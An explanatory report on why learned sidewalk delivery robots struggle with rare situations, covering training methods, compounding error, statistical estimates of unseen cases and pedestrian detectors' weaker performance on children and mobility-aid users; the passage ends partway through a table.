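# Long-tail edge cases for learned robots in public pedestrian spaces

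## Sidewalk robots, how they learn to drive, and what an edge case is

Sidewalk robots are wheeled or legged machines that travel among pedestrians at about walking or jogging speed. Most deliver restaurant meals and groceries over a mile or two. The category also includes security robots that patrol car parks and malls, and humanoid robots when they walk in public, but delivery robots have the largest fleets and most of the public evidence concerns them. Their software learns much of its behaviour from recorded or simulated driving, in which most encounters are ordinary. Problems arise in the unusual ones, such as meeting a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk, a stroller, a small child, a turning bus or a pane of clean glass.

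Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the American company's annual report for 2025, describes an ordinary trip. The robot starts at a depot near the delivery area, accepts an order from a platform such as Uber Eats, drives to the restaurant and waits outside while a message alerts the staff. They load the food, the robot drives to the address, and the customer comes out to the curb and unlocks the lid. At night the robot returns to the depot to recharge.

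Problems can arise on each leg of the trip. Café tables may have narrowed the sidewalk since yesterday, or a building site may have closed it. Someone walking ahead may stop suddenly to read a message. At the corner, a person may already be on the curb ramp that the robot needs, and a turning driver may be looking for people rather than a waist-high robot. The mobile connection may drop just when the robot needs help. The robot also has to cross roads often. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives totals of 10 million deliveries, 22 million kilometres and about 200 million road crossings, or about 2 kilometres and 20 crossings per delivery, presumably including empty return legs.

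### Fleets and machines

In April 2026, the Estonian company Starship had more than 3,000 robots at about 300 locations in eight countries. Serve had over 2,000 at the end of 2025. Coco Robotics of California has built more than 1,000, according to Musa's *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (2026). Robot.com has over 500 machines (*Robot.com and Sodexo Sign Seven-Year Agreement to Expand Partnership*, 2026). Its wheeled robots deliver on university campuses, and it offers its humanoid to factories, warehouses and food-service firms.

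Figures for distance driven are less precise. Coco Robotics (2026) reported "millions of miles" of operation in February, but Musa's November article gives only "more than one million". According to Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*, 127 Starship robots drove 116,000 kilometres in 2018, and 2,414 drove 5.2 million kilometres in 2025. The company says it cut human interventions per kilometre by seven-eighths. An intervention is a human taking over or resetting a robot that has failed or asked for help. If that cut spans the same years, total interventions still grew more than fivefold, because distance grew about 45-fold.

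The robots vary considerably in size and speed, and a robot's top speed may not be its sidewalk speed. Coco Robotics' *Ultra Low Cost Purpose Built Autonomous Vehicles* lists speeds of up to 5 mph on sidewalks and, in some markets, up to 15 mph in bike lanes and on roads. The newer model, described in Coco Robotics' *Meet Coco 2*, also reaches its top speed on streets and in bike lanes, according to Jones's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (2026). Avride's *delivery robot* lists a top speed of 8 km/h, but the robot weighs about 150 pounds, according to PhillyVoice's *More food delivery robots* (2026). In slides for the Kentucky legislature, DoorDash distinguishes sidewalk robots, for trips under 2 miles, from its own larger Dot, which also uses roads and bike lanes and which the company likens to "a cautious cyclist".

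| Machine | Weight | Top speed | Range on one charge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | 35 kg | 6 km/h | – | Hindustan Times |
| Serve, third generation | – | 18 km/h | 77 km | Serve Robotics |
| Coco robocourier | 45 kg | 8 km/h on sidewalks, 24 km/h elsewhere | 33 km | Coco Robotics |
| Coco 2 | – | 21 km/h | 32 km | Coco Robotics |
| Avride | 68 kg | 8 km/h | 50 km | Avride; weight from PhillyVoice |
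| DoorDash Dot | 159 kg | 32 km/h | – | DoorDash |

Kinetic energy grows with mass and with the square of speed. At top speed and without cargo, Starship's robot has about 49 joules and Dot about 6,300, roughly 130 times as much. The safety record of Starship's robots at walking pace is therefore weak evidence about Dot's safety. At full speed, Dot also falls outside the usual meaning of a sidewalk robot.

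### The control loop

A robot drives by repeating a loop many times a second, starting with input from its sensors. Cameras supply colour and texture. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, ultrasonic sensors do much the same with sound at short range, and GPS gives a rough position. A company representative explains in a video from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that Avride's engineers reused the software and sensors of self-driving cars, including a lidar and six cameras for each robot.

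Detection software then identifies features in the sensor data, such as pedestrians, poles and curbs. Tracking links these detections over time to estimate a pedestrian's path and speed, and prediction extends that path a few seconds ahead. Detection nearly always uses a learned model, and prediction often does. Serve uses trained models to identify sidewalk surfaces, intersections, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and to predict where moving objects will go.

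The driving policy uses all of this to set the robot's steering and speed. Engineers can write the policy by hand, typically as a search for the best path that keeps clear of every predicted position, or they can train it. In many systems, the policy also relies on a map of sidewalks, ramps and crossings that staff prepared beforehand. Errors in one stage affect the stages after it. If the detector misses a child, the predictor makes no prediction for that child, and the policy can plan a path through the place where the child is standing.

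For that reason, operators add a fallback, usually a simple hand-written or mechanical one. Serve's robots brake automatically to avoid a collision, even when a remote supervisor is steering them towards it, and a mechanical brake stops them if power or computing fails. Stopping is a poor fallback in the middle of a street, so Starship adds a simple back-up computer used only to get a failed robot to the other side.

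Remote operators watch or steer the robots over a network connection. Coco's operators work at a screen with turn-by-turn directions, obstruction alerts, a troubleshooting guide and tools for annotating the map. How often operators intervene depends on the company. Starship reports 125,000 road crossings a day without active human supervision, whereas Serve says its supervisors may assist at intersection crossings. Both companies describe their robots as "Level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that can drive without human oversight within set conditions.

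### How a driving policy learns

The most common method is imitation learning. People steer robots remotely while a computer records the camera images and the steering, and engineers then adjust a model until its output matches what the human did next. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy named FlowPilot, whose training data included 300 hours of such driving, about 19.4 million video frames, collected from 281 robots in several cities. FlowPilot takes 11 consecutive frames from one camera, the robot's position and a GPS destination, and returns a path for the next four seconds. At 20 frames a second, 11 frames cover about half a second, so if a child disappeared behind a parked van two seconds ago, none of the images the model receives would show the child.

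FlowPilot is an end-to-end model, meaning one network turns images into a path without separate stages for detection and prediction. Engineers don't have to list in advance every category of thing a robot might meet, but they also have no intermediate output to inspect when the robot drives badly. Coco combines end-to-end networks with detailed maps and human oversight.

Learning by copying recorded paths has a well-known difficulty that matters for rare situations. People pass a lamp post sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a model that learns the average of the two will aim at the post. FlowPilot avoids this by sorting the recorded paths into typical manoeuvres. The model scores how well each manoeuvre fits the scene, then refines each candidate step by step from a rough, partly random path into a smooth one.

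The other difficulty is compounding error. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the path that human drivers followed, where the recordings are less useful, so its next mistake is likely to be larger. Competent drivers seldom get into bad positions, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of them.

He and colleagues add those examples afterwards. A person watches the trained policy drive and takes over when it plans something unsafe or rude. Each takeover pairs the path the policy proposed with the correction the person preferred, and further training makes the correction more probable relative to the proposed path. The team used about 13,000 frames of intervention data, some from simulation, or roughly one for every 1,500 frames of recorded driving. The companies describe a similar cycle. Serve expects its models to improve with the edge cases its fleet meets every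 day, and Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, credits human corrections with improving the fleet "with every edge case". The method is efficient because it concentrates on moments where copying failed, but the policy can learn only from situations that have already happened and that the person watching noticed in time.

Reinforcement learning in simulation lets engineers train a robot on rare events without waiting for them to happen. The policy drives in a virtual city, where it receives a numerical reward for progress and loses points for collisions or for leaving the sidewalk. Over many attempts, training favours the actions that raise the total. Engineers can stage a rare event ten thousand times in an afternoon without anyone getting hurt. Coco builds simulated streets with software from the chipmaker Nvidia and generates artificial scenarios with pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles to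 train its models on edge cases before a robot leaves the warehouse. However, a person or a generative model has to create each event first, and the simulated pedestrians have to move like real ones.

### What counts as an edge case

Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, defines edge cases in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) as things that software developers and simulators have not yet modelled. Learned systems need a slightly wider definition, in which an edge case is a situation that the designers and the training data did not cover, or covered too thinly for reliable behaviour. Having ten recordings of a person on crutches among millions of frames may leave a policy about as unprepared as having none would.

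People use the term "edge case" for at least three things. One is a rare object, such as a sofa left on the sidewalk or an unusual type of wheelchair. These objects are mainly hard to detect, and training on more pictures of them often helps. Another is a rare behaviour, which can cause problems even when the detector works perfectly. For example, the detector marks a pedestrian and the predictor extends the pedestrian's path forwards, but the pedestrian is filming a friend and walks backwards.

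Other edge cases are rare combinations of ordinary things. Bus shelters, rain and grey skies are all common, but a robot that handles each separately may still fail when they coincide. Kumar points out that winter dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect, and that a rainstorm can wash it transparent again. Combinations are also the hardest kind of edge case to collect because their number grows so fast. Twenty ordinary conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

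These situations form the long tail, the many kinds of events that are each rare but common as a group. At Starship's rate of 125,000 crossings a day, an event that occurs once in a million crossings happens about every eight days.

Whether a situation is rare depends on the data set. A model's training distribution is the mix of situations in the data it learned from, including how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between that mix and what the robot encounters in use. Operators cause such shifts whenever they expand. Starship operated on more than 65 American university campuses in April 2026, and in June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it was shifting its focus to grocery chains and hot food. Pedestrians on campus are mostly young adults. Routes from supermarkets to homes probably have more strollers, small children and elderly people, so an encounter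 that was an edge case on campus may happen every day there.

Operators try to limit the problem by setting an operational design domain, which is the set of places, times, weather and speeds in which they say the robot can work. PhillyVoice's *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks* (2026) reports that Avride's service in central Philadelphia runs from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. at up to 5 mph, and that its robots have operated in all types of weather. A robot can meet an edge case even when every condition of its domain holds, because an operator can exclude snow, darkness or a steep street but cannot keep blind pedestrians or running toddlers off a public sidewalk.

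### Why sidewalks are less structured than roads

Self-driving cars also face a long tail of edge cases, but roads make traffic easier to predict. Painted lanes show where each vehicle should be, signals and signs determine who goes first, and most traffic in a lane moves the same way. Sidewalks have no lanes, and people on them walk in both directions, stand and talk, and can turn around within a single step without signalling.

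Few rules govern who yields to whom. Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians but requires them to yield to people and cyclists, and limits them to 12 mph on sidewalks. Avride's robots customarily give way to vehicles as well. These rules don't specify how a robot should yield on a sidewalk barely wider than a wheelchair, where it may have nowhere to go.

Obstacles also change from day to day. He and colleagues mention construction, abandoned furniture and parked scooters, along with layouts that vary between neighbourhoods of the same city. Broken pavement and unexpected building work often make robots stall, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. Maps therefore go out of date quickly. Coco's software and staff update its city maps continuously, and its robots log each obstacle with a category and an estimated duration.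 Coco shares these logs with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, and the two companies are exploring whether the app's users could confirm that an obstacle has gone (Coco Robotics, 2026). Satellite positioning is a poor substitute for a current map, because errors of a few metres are common between tall buildings and can put a robot's estimated position in the roadway or inside a shop.

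A sidewalk robot is slow and light. At 6 km/h it can stop almost at once, which a car on a motorway cannot do. It loses much of that advantage at higher speeds. With the same braking force, it needs nine times the distance to stop from 18 km/h as from 6 km/h. Stopping can also cause problems on a sidewalk, because the stationary robot becomes an obstacle that a person in a wheelchair may be unable to get around.

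## Why training on typical data leaves rare situations unlearned

Training adjusts a driving policy to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss at a recorded moment measures how far the model's output is from what the human operator did next. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) state a common form of this objective for MIMIC, a policy they trained on recordings from Coco's robots. At each moment the model assigns probabilities to possible paths, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the path the operator took. The average weights all moments equally, so a situation affects training in proportion to how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

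Suppose that wheelchair users make up 0.1% of a robot's encounters and that the policy mishandles half of them, while it mishandles 0.5% of all other encounters. The total error is 0.001 × 50% plus 0.999 × 0.5%, or about 0.55%. Eliminating every error with wheelchair users would lower the total by 0.05 percentage points. Halving the error on other encounters would lower it by 0.25 points, five times as much, but the robot would still mishandle half of its encounters with wheelchair users.

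The same thing happens when engineers choose between finished models. They usually train several versions and keep the one with the lowest error on data held back from training. If one version failed every wheelchair user but cut the ordinary error to 0.4%, its total error would be 0.50% and they would choose it. A separate score for wheelchair encounters would expose the problem, but a test set of 10,000 encounters contains only about ten of them. A policy that fails half the time will usually fail between two and eight of those ten, so engineers can hardly tell from the separate score whether a policy has improved or was just lucky.

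Engineers can also give rare encounters more weight in training. If each wheelchair encounter counts 100 times, errors on these encounters outweigh errors on ordinary ones by about ten to one, so training concentrates on them. This works only if someone has labelled the wheelchair encounters, and ten recordings repeated 100 times still show the same ten people on the same ten sidewalks. He, Ma and colleagues had about 50 hours of recordings, mostly of driving straight ahead. They sorted these by manoeuvre, such as turning or stopping, and discarded part of the straight driving. This balances the robot's manoeuvres but only indirectly changes the mix of people it meets.

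### Estimating what the data have missed

Reweighting does nothing for kinds of encounter that are missing from the data. The Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, can still estimate their combined share of encounters. It puts the chance that the next encounter will be of an unseen kind at f₁/n, where n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The reasoning is that an encounter's kind is missing from the rest of the log only if it occurred once, so f₁ of the n encounters would have been new to a robot that had experienced all the others.

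Suppose a log of 10,000 encounters contains 120 kinds that occurred once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. For a trip with 50 encounters, the chance of at least one new kind is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives this estimate's worst-case mean squared error as about 0.61/n. With 10,000 encounters, that is an error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 0.5% or 2%. The trip calculation also assumes that encounters are independent, but unfamiliar ones probably cluster, for example around a street festival, in which case fewer trips include any and some include many.

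The answer also depends on how finely someone sorts encounters into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. The data contained 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone, 44 with sensor tilt added, and 78 with movement intensity added. The paper also extends the method from kinds that never occurred to kinds that occurred fewer than some minimum number of times. With a minimum of five and still finer categories, about 95% of the probability fell in kinds below that minimum, and 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis gave about the same figure. The agreement is weak evidence of a general law, because 275 admissions spread over a long list of diagnosis codes will leave few codes with five cases.

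How rare a situation is depends on how narrowly a robot company defines it. A large fleet has met wheelchair users thousands of times, but nearly every encounter is new if the categories are as specific as "power wheelchair approaching from behind on wet pavement at dusk." The useful categories are those that require the robot to drive differently, and engineers know only some of them in advance.

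Because a robot may handle a new kind of encounter well, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next test will produce a new kind of failure. Developers tend to check results as they arrive and stop testing when the numbers look good. This invalidates ordinary confidence limits, because a lucky streak can prompt them to stop.

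Li and colleagues avoid the problem with an imaginary bet. To test whether new failures occur at a rate of 1% or more, they imagine a gambler who wins a little on every test without a new failure and loses much more on every test with one. If the true rate were 1% or more, the gambler could not expect a profit, so a large enough profit at any point in testing rules that rate out. On records of AI coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a corrected version of Good-Turing. The tests must be independent samples of the conditions of use, or of a mix that differs from them in a known way, so a pilot fleet that drives the same few streets every day doesn't qualify.

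### Many rare causes or a few frequent ones

Companies fix failures as they find them, and how much this helps depends on how many causes the failures have. Philip Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, illustrates this with two imaginary self-driving cars. Each has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises per car.

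Suppose two self-driving cars each encounter a surprise once every million miles on average, and engineers test each car for a billion miles. The first car's surprises have 100 equally common causes. Each turns up about ten times during the test, so the engineers may be able to fix them all. The second car's surprises have 100,000 causes, each of which occurs about once in 100 billion miles, so the test reveals only about 1% of them. After the engineers fix every cause they found, the second car averages 1.01 million miles between surprises.

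The same arithmetic applies to sidewalk fleets. Suppose, for illustration, that Starship's robots started with one failure per 1,000 kilometres and that engineers permanently fixed each cause the first time it appeared. With 100 equally common causes, the engineers would almost certainly have found them all within the first million kilometres. With 100,000, they would have found only about 20% over the fleet's entire 22 million kilometres, and the robots would still fail about once every 1,250 kilometres.

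Failures in real fleets probably have a few frequent causes and very many rare ones, so early repairs bring large gains and progress slows once the frequent causes are fixed. Starship's reported seven-eighths cut in interventions per kilometre suggests that many of the early interventions had frequent causes, but it is little help in predicting how quickly the rest will fall. A company could learn more by applying Good-Turing to its own failure log. About 99% of the failures in the test of Koopman's second car would have a cause that appeared only once, compared with almost none in the test of the first. If most failures in a log are one-offs, fixing them individually probably won't help much.

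Koopman's slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the two cars are hypothetical. The argument also depends on each repair removing only one cause, but some repairs remove more. For example, a rule to stop for any unidentified object on the path could prevent thousands of different collisions, though it would also cause many needless stops. Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make vehicles acceptably safe, so they must also detect unfamiliar situations.

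### Compounding error

A policy can also create rare situations, because its small mistakes compound. If a robot has drifted half a metre towards the curb as a stroller approaches, the recordings may not contain the response it needs, even if they contain many strollers.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly a robot's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in situations that the human drivers also encountered, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes stayed isolated, the expected number would be Tε. But the first mistake can happen at any step and can spoil every step after it, so the expected number can grow as T²ε. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. With an error rate of 0.01%, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 over that run, whereas the quadratic bound is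 100. This bound is a worst case, though some artificial tasks do show quadratic growth.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy first learns from human demonstrations, then drives by itself while an expert records the correct action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these examples to the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat the cycle, so the policy also learns from the situations its own driving produces.

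With DAgger, the extra penalty is roughly uTε, where u is the largest penalty a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T. If the robot has dropped off a curb and nobody can steer it back, u may be as large as T, and the extra penalty again grows with the square of T.

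According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), good corrections are hard to give on a moving robot because constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the robot oscillate. A DAgger variant called HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over and when to hand back control, much as in the takeovers FlowPilot learned from.

He, Ma and colleagues generate artificial examples of a robot recovering after it leaves its path. They reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions, shift the robot's path off course, render what the camera would have seen, and pair those images with a path back. On a test set of such deviations, adding these examples to the training data cut the position error by 29% at one second ahead, but by only 6% at eight seconds ahead.

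Like FlowPilot's takeovers, these methods can't supply encounters that never happened, and DAgger still minimises an average over the situations the policy gets into.

### How far later theory narrows the problem

The quadratic bound results partly from how the policy learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth if training uses the logarithmic loss described above and the same model makes every decision. Error then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and it doesn't grow at all if the total reward for a task has a fixed range. Under these conditions, asking an expert for corrections doesn't further reduce error in the worst case.

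The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. People who drive robots don't meet the second condition, since they may pass the same lamp post on either side. Foster and colleagues showed that for such experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Steering is also harder to imitate than a choice among fixed options, such as a chess move, because a model will almost never reproduce a steering angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, simple policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof constructs two systems that can't be told apart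 from the demonstrations, and a policy that copies the expert closely will make at least one of them unstable. This is also a worst case, and longer tasks did not increase the error in Foster and colleagues' test on a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices keep errors from growing exponentially, without requiring repeated help from an expert. Engineers can add small random disturbances to the controls while a person demonstrates, so that the recordings include returns to the path. In a stable system, they can instead use action chunking, in which the policy executes a short sequence of actions before using a new observation. Sidewalk policies such as FlowPilot output a path for a lower-level controller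 to follow, so they are probably close to the stable case as long as the robot stays on level pavement.

Chunking can delay a robot's reaction to pedestrians. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems for robot arms act on one plan for as long as 0.5 to 1 second. In that time, a sidewalk robot moving at 5 mph would travel 1.1 to 2.2 metres without responding to anything new.

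Zeng and colleagues also doubt that compounding error is the main reason chunking helps. In four simulated tasks and two real ones, they found that chunking helped mostly because human demonstrators rely on memory, while the policies received only the last frame or two. Measures against compounding error made less difference, and with a long enough history, the policies that replanned most frequently did best. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helped even when the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues attribute that result to limited training data or a demonstrator that often failed.

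If the finding holds for sidewalk robots, giving them a longer history would help more than having them commit to actions for longer. MIMIC receives 16 frames at five per second, or about three seconds of history. That is long enough to include the child behind the parked van, whom FlowPilot's half-second input would miss.

### Whether more data or larger models solve the problem

A large enough fleet will eventually record any one known situation. If wheelchair users make up 0.1% of encounters, a log of 10 million encounters contains 10,000 encounters with them. But each increase in data also reaches still rarer situations, which makes it hard to cover the tail as a whole. This weakens the common argument that larger fleets will eventually record everything that matters and larger models will learn it.

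In a standard model of long tails, the frequency of the r-th most common kind of situation is proportional to 1/r^β, where a smaller β means a heavier tail. After n encounters, most kinds rarer than about one in n are still missing from the log. The missing kinds' combined share of encounters therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−(β−1)/β), which is very slow when β is close to 1.

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that learning is slower still, because training on common cases disturbs what the model has learned about rare ones. In the paper's model, a case with frequency p appears about pT times in T training steps, and each appearance moves the relevant weight in the right direction. Common cases with several acceptable answers push the same weight back and forth at random. The resulting noise grows as √(T/d), where d is the dimension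 of the input, so the model learns the rare case reliably only once T exceeds about 1/(dp²). A case ten times rarer needs 100 times as many steps, and therefore ten times as many appearances.

The table gives the effect of a tenfold increase in data under each calculation.

| Tail | Share of encounters of missing kinds | Tail error in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | falls by a factor of 3.2 | falls by a factor of 1.8 |
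| β = 1.25 (heavier) | falls by a factor of 1.6 | falls by a factor of 1.3 |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work for Mobileye, which sells driving systems and promotes its own way around the problem. Their network has a single hidden layer, and they only conjecture that deep networks do worse. Their most important assumption is that the correct answer for each rare case is arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help with another. This rules out the transfer of knowledge between cases, which is the main reason to expect large models to help.

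Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into accuracy on well-covered and poorly covered kinds of encounter, each weighted by its share of encounters. If 1.2% of encounters are poorly covered and the policy handles 60% of those correctly, those encounters add 0.48 percentage points to the overall error rate, however well the policy handles the rest. Without more examples of the poorly covered kinds, a larger model can reduce that figure only through transfer, by applying what it learned from other kinds.

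Transfer is most likely when a rare situation looks unusual but calls for a familiar response. A robot that has learned to go around boxes, bins and scooters has a fair chance of going around a sofa. Transfer is least likely when a situation looks familiar but calls for a different response. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a stop sign on a pole with someone's hand on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding it, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Training on more recordings of fixed signs may strengthen the wrong response to a held one. Koopman also describes nearly driving between a person and a dog before realising that the dog was straining against a leash too thin to see. Sidewalk robots often meet dogs on leashes, and a policy that has learned to steer through gaps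 between obstacles could make the same mistake.

Targeted data doesn't always fix such errors either. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's self-driving cars to stop for school buses, without success. He speculates that end-to-end models make bad habits hard to remove, and he expects artificially generated scenes to help with unusual combinations without solving the problem. But he goes too far in counting every mistake by a vehicle with working equipment as a gap in training, because a model with a very short memory will make some mistakes that no amount of training data can fix.

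He, Ma and colleagues ran a small test of broad pretraining by comparing MIMIC with CityWalker, a model that had learned to navigate from web videos. A pedestrian crossed the robot's path twice on each route, in four outdoor environments, by day and night. The original CityWalker avoided the pedestrian 18% of the time, and retraining it on the Coco recordings raised this to 29%. MIMIC, which used the same recordings, reached 76%.

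Training on web video alone was inadequate here, even for an event as common as someone crossing the robot's path. MIMIC did much better than CityWalker, but the reason is unclear because MIMIC had a different architecture as well as added recovery examples. MIMIC also benefited from another kind of broad pretraining, since its image encoder started from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. General visual knowledge may therefore transfer to sidewalks more easily than knowledge of how to move among people.

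## Detecting wheelchair users, strollers and children

A driving policy can give way only to people the robot has detected. Most robots detect people in several steps, and a person's unusual shape, low height, partly hidden body or attached object can cause an error at any step. An end-to-end policy such as FlowPilot has to get the same information from its images.

### From an image to a predicted path

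*Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (Tong, Simoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the first steps, detecting and locating pedestrians, on a small robot driven manually along campus sidewalks in Stockholm. A stereo camera 68 cm above the ground sent images to YOLOv8, an off-the-shelf detector, which drew a box around each pedestrian. The camera also estimated the distance to each part of the scene, and combining this with the box gave the pedestrian's position.

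A detector of this kind gives each of many candidate boxes a class, such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It discards boxes that score below a threshold. Many detectors also discard a box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one, because the two usually show the same person, but this can remove the box around a toddler standing in front of a parent.

A detector's confidence threshold strongly affects how many pedestrians it misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images that cars had recorded in 31 European cities, with 194,909 labelled pedestrians. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed 5.5% of them when it kept every candidate detection and 51% when it kept only those scoring at least 0.75. Most of the pedestrians it missed at the higher threshold had been detected but discarded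 because of their low scores. Engineers can lower the threshold, but the robot will then brake for more shadows and posters.

*A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a powered wheelchair that locates pedestrians from the distance readings inside each detection box. The position error was usually under 10 cm and at most about 18 cm. The planner surrounds each pedestrian with an ellipse that extends at least 50 cm in one direction and 40 cm in the other, which is ample for someone walking alone. But the detector recognises only people, and the front wheels of a stroller may be a metre ahead of the parent pushing it. A robot with the same design would need another way to detect the stroller.

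A tracker then links the boxes from successive images into a track, which gives the pedestrian's velocity. At 15 images a second, a 10 cm error in one of two consecutive positions changes the estimated speed by 1.5 m/s, more than walking pace. Trackers therefore smooth the estimate over many images. If a lamp post hides the pedestrian and the tracker loses the link, it has to start a new track with no history.

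Prediction often relies on the class label as well as the measured motion. A label can help, since a bicycle will probably move faster than a pedestrian, but people don't always move as their label suggests. *Google self-driving car encounters unexpected test scenario* (Thornton, 2016) reported that one of Google's test cars had met a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck.

### Datasets of people with mobility aids

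Developers train many off-the-shelf detectors on COCO, an image dataset whose 80 classes include skateboards and skis but not wheelchairs or strollers. Such a detector may still label a wheelchair user as a person, but it has no class for the wheelchair.

Researchers have built several specialised datasets, all small or artificial. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes the first two in the table below. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) describe the next two, including their own, in *PMMA*. The last is from *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026).

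| Dataset | Images | Setting | Mobility aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Aid | over 17,000 | hospitals and other indoor spaces | wheelchairs, crutches, walking frames |
| Unnamed custom set | 5,819 | – | wheelchairs, crutches, walking frames, sticks, mobility scooters |
| X-World | 72,000 | computer simulation | wheelchairs, canes and others |
| PMMA | about 28,000 | one outdoor parking lot | wheelchairs, walkers, canes |
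| WCID | 467, for testing only | – | wheelchairs, sorted by configuration |

Liu and colleagues filmed graduate students in Montreal taking turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. They trained seven detectors on part of the footage and scored them on the rest by average precision, which measures how well a detector finds each person, chooses the right class and draws an accurate box. The best detector for each class scored 72% on people wheeling themselves, 52% on people walking with a walker, 44% on pedestrians without an aid and 14% on cane users.

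The detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, so the low score doesn't mean that a robot would drive into most of them. The robot would still detect a person, but it would have no sign that the person might be unsteady or slow to step aside. A cane is thin and fills few pixels, so this mislabelling is likely to persist even with more training images.

The score for wheelchairs probably overstates how well detection would work on the street. The same three chairs appear throughout the footage, the students don't use wheelchairs in daily life, and the camera pointed down from a four-metre pole. A robot on the street will encounter unfamiliar chairs and see them from about seat height. Ahmed and colleagues point out that wheelchairs vary in frame, propulsion and appearance, and that the occupant or a bag may hide the parts that distinguish them. They trained classifiers on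 other images and tested them on WCID. The convolutional models did well on sharp images but worse on heavily blurred ones, and a robot's images can blur when it moves in poor light.

Strollers have received even less attention. PMMA and the first two datasets in the table have no class for them. The driving dataset nuScenes labels strollers and wheelchairs, but its standard detection test excludes both, so scores on it don't measure how well a model detects either.

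Social policy researcher Ian Moura argues in *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that treating disabled people as "edge cases" nearly guarantees unequal treatment, and that detection failures come from design decisions rather than from anyone being hard to recognise. The cane results suggest that some people are harder to classify. But Moura is right about priorities, because engineers decide which classes to label, how many examples to collect and whether to report a separate error rate. All five datasets together contain fewer real photographs of mobility aids than a camera running at 15 frames a second records in two hours.

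Adding more categories also has limits. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) argue in *Disability, Bias, and AI* that disability is too varied and changeable to fit a fixed list of classes. They also cite the anthropologist Karen Nakamura's point that the people who label training images may fail to recognise wheelchair users.

### Whom detectors miss

Researchers have measured how detection performance varies with age more thoroughly than how it varies with mobility aids. An early paper, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019), found that detectors did clearly worse on children than on adults.

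*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with eight deep-learning detectors and four sets of street images recorded from cars. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians as adults or children, including only those at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. On average the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night they missed 63% of children and 38% of adults.

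| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
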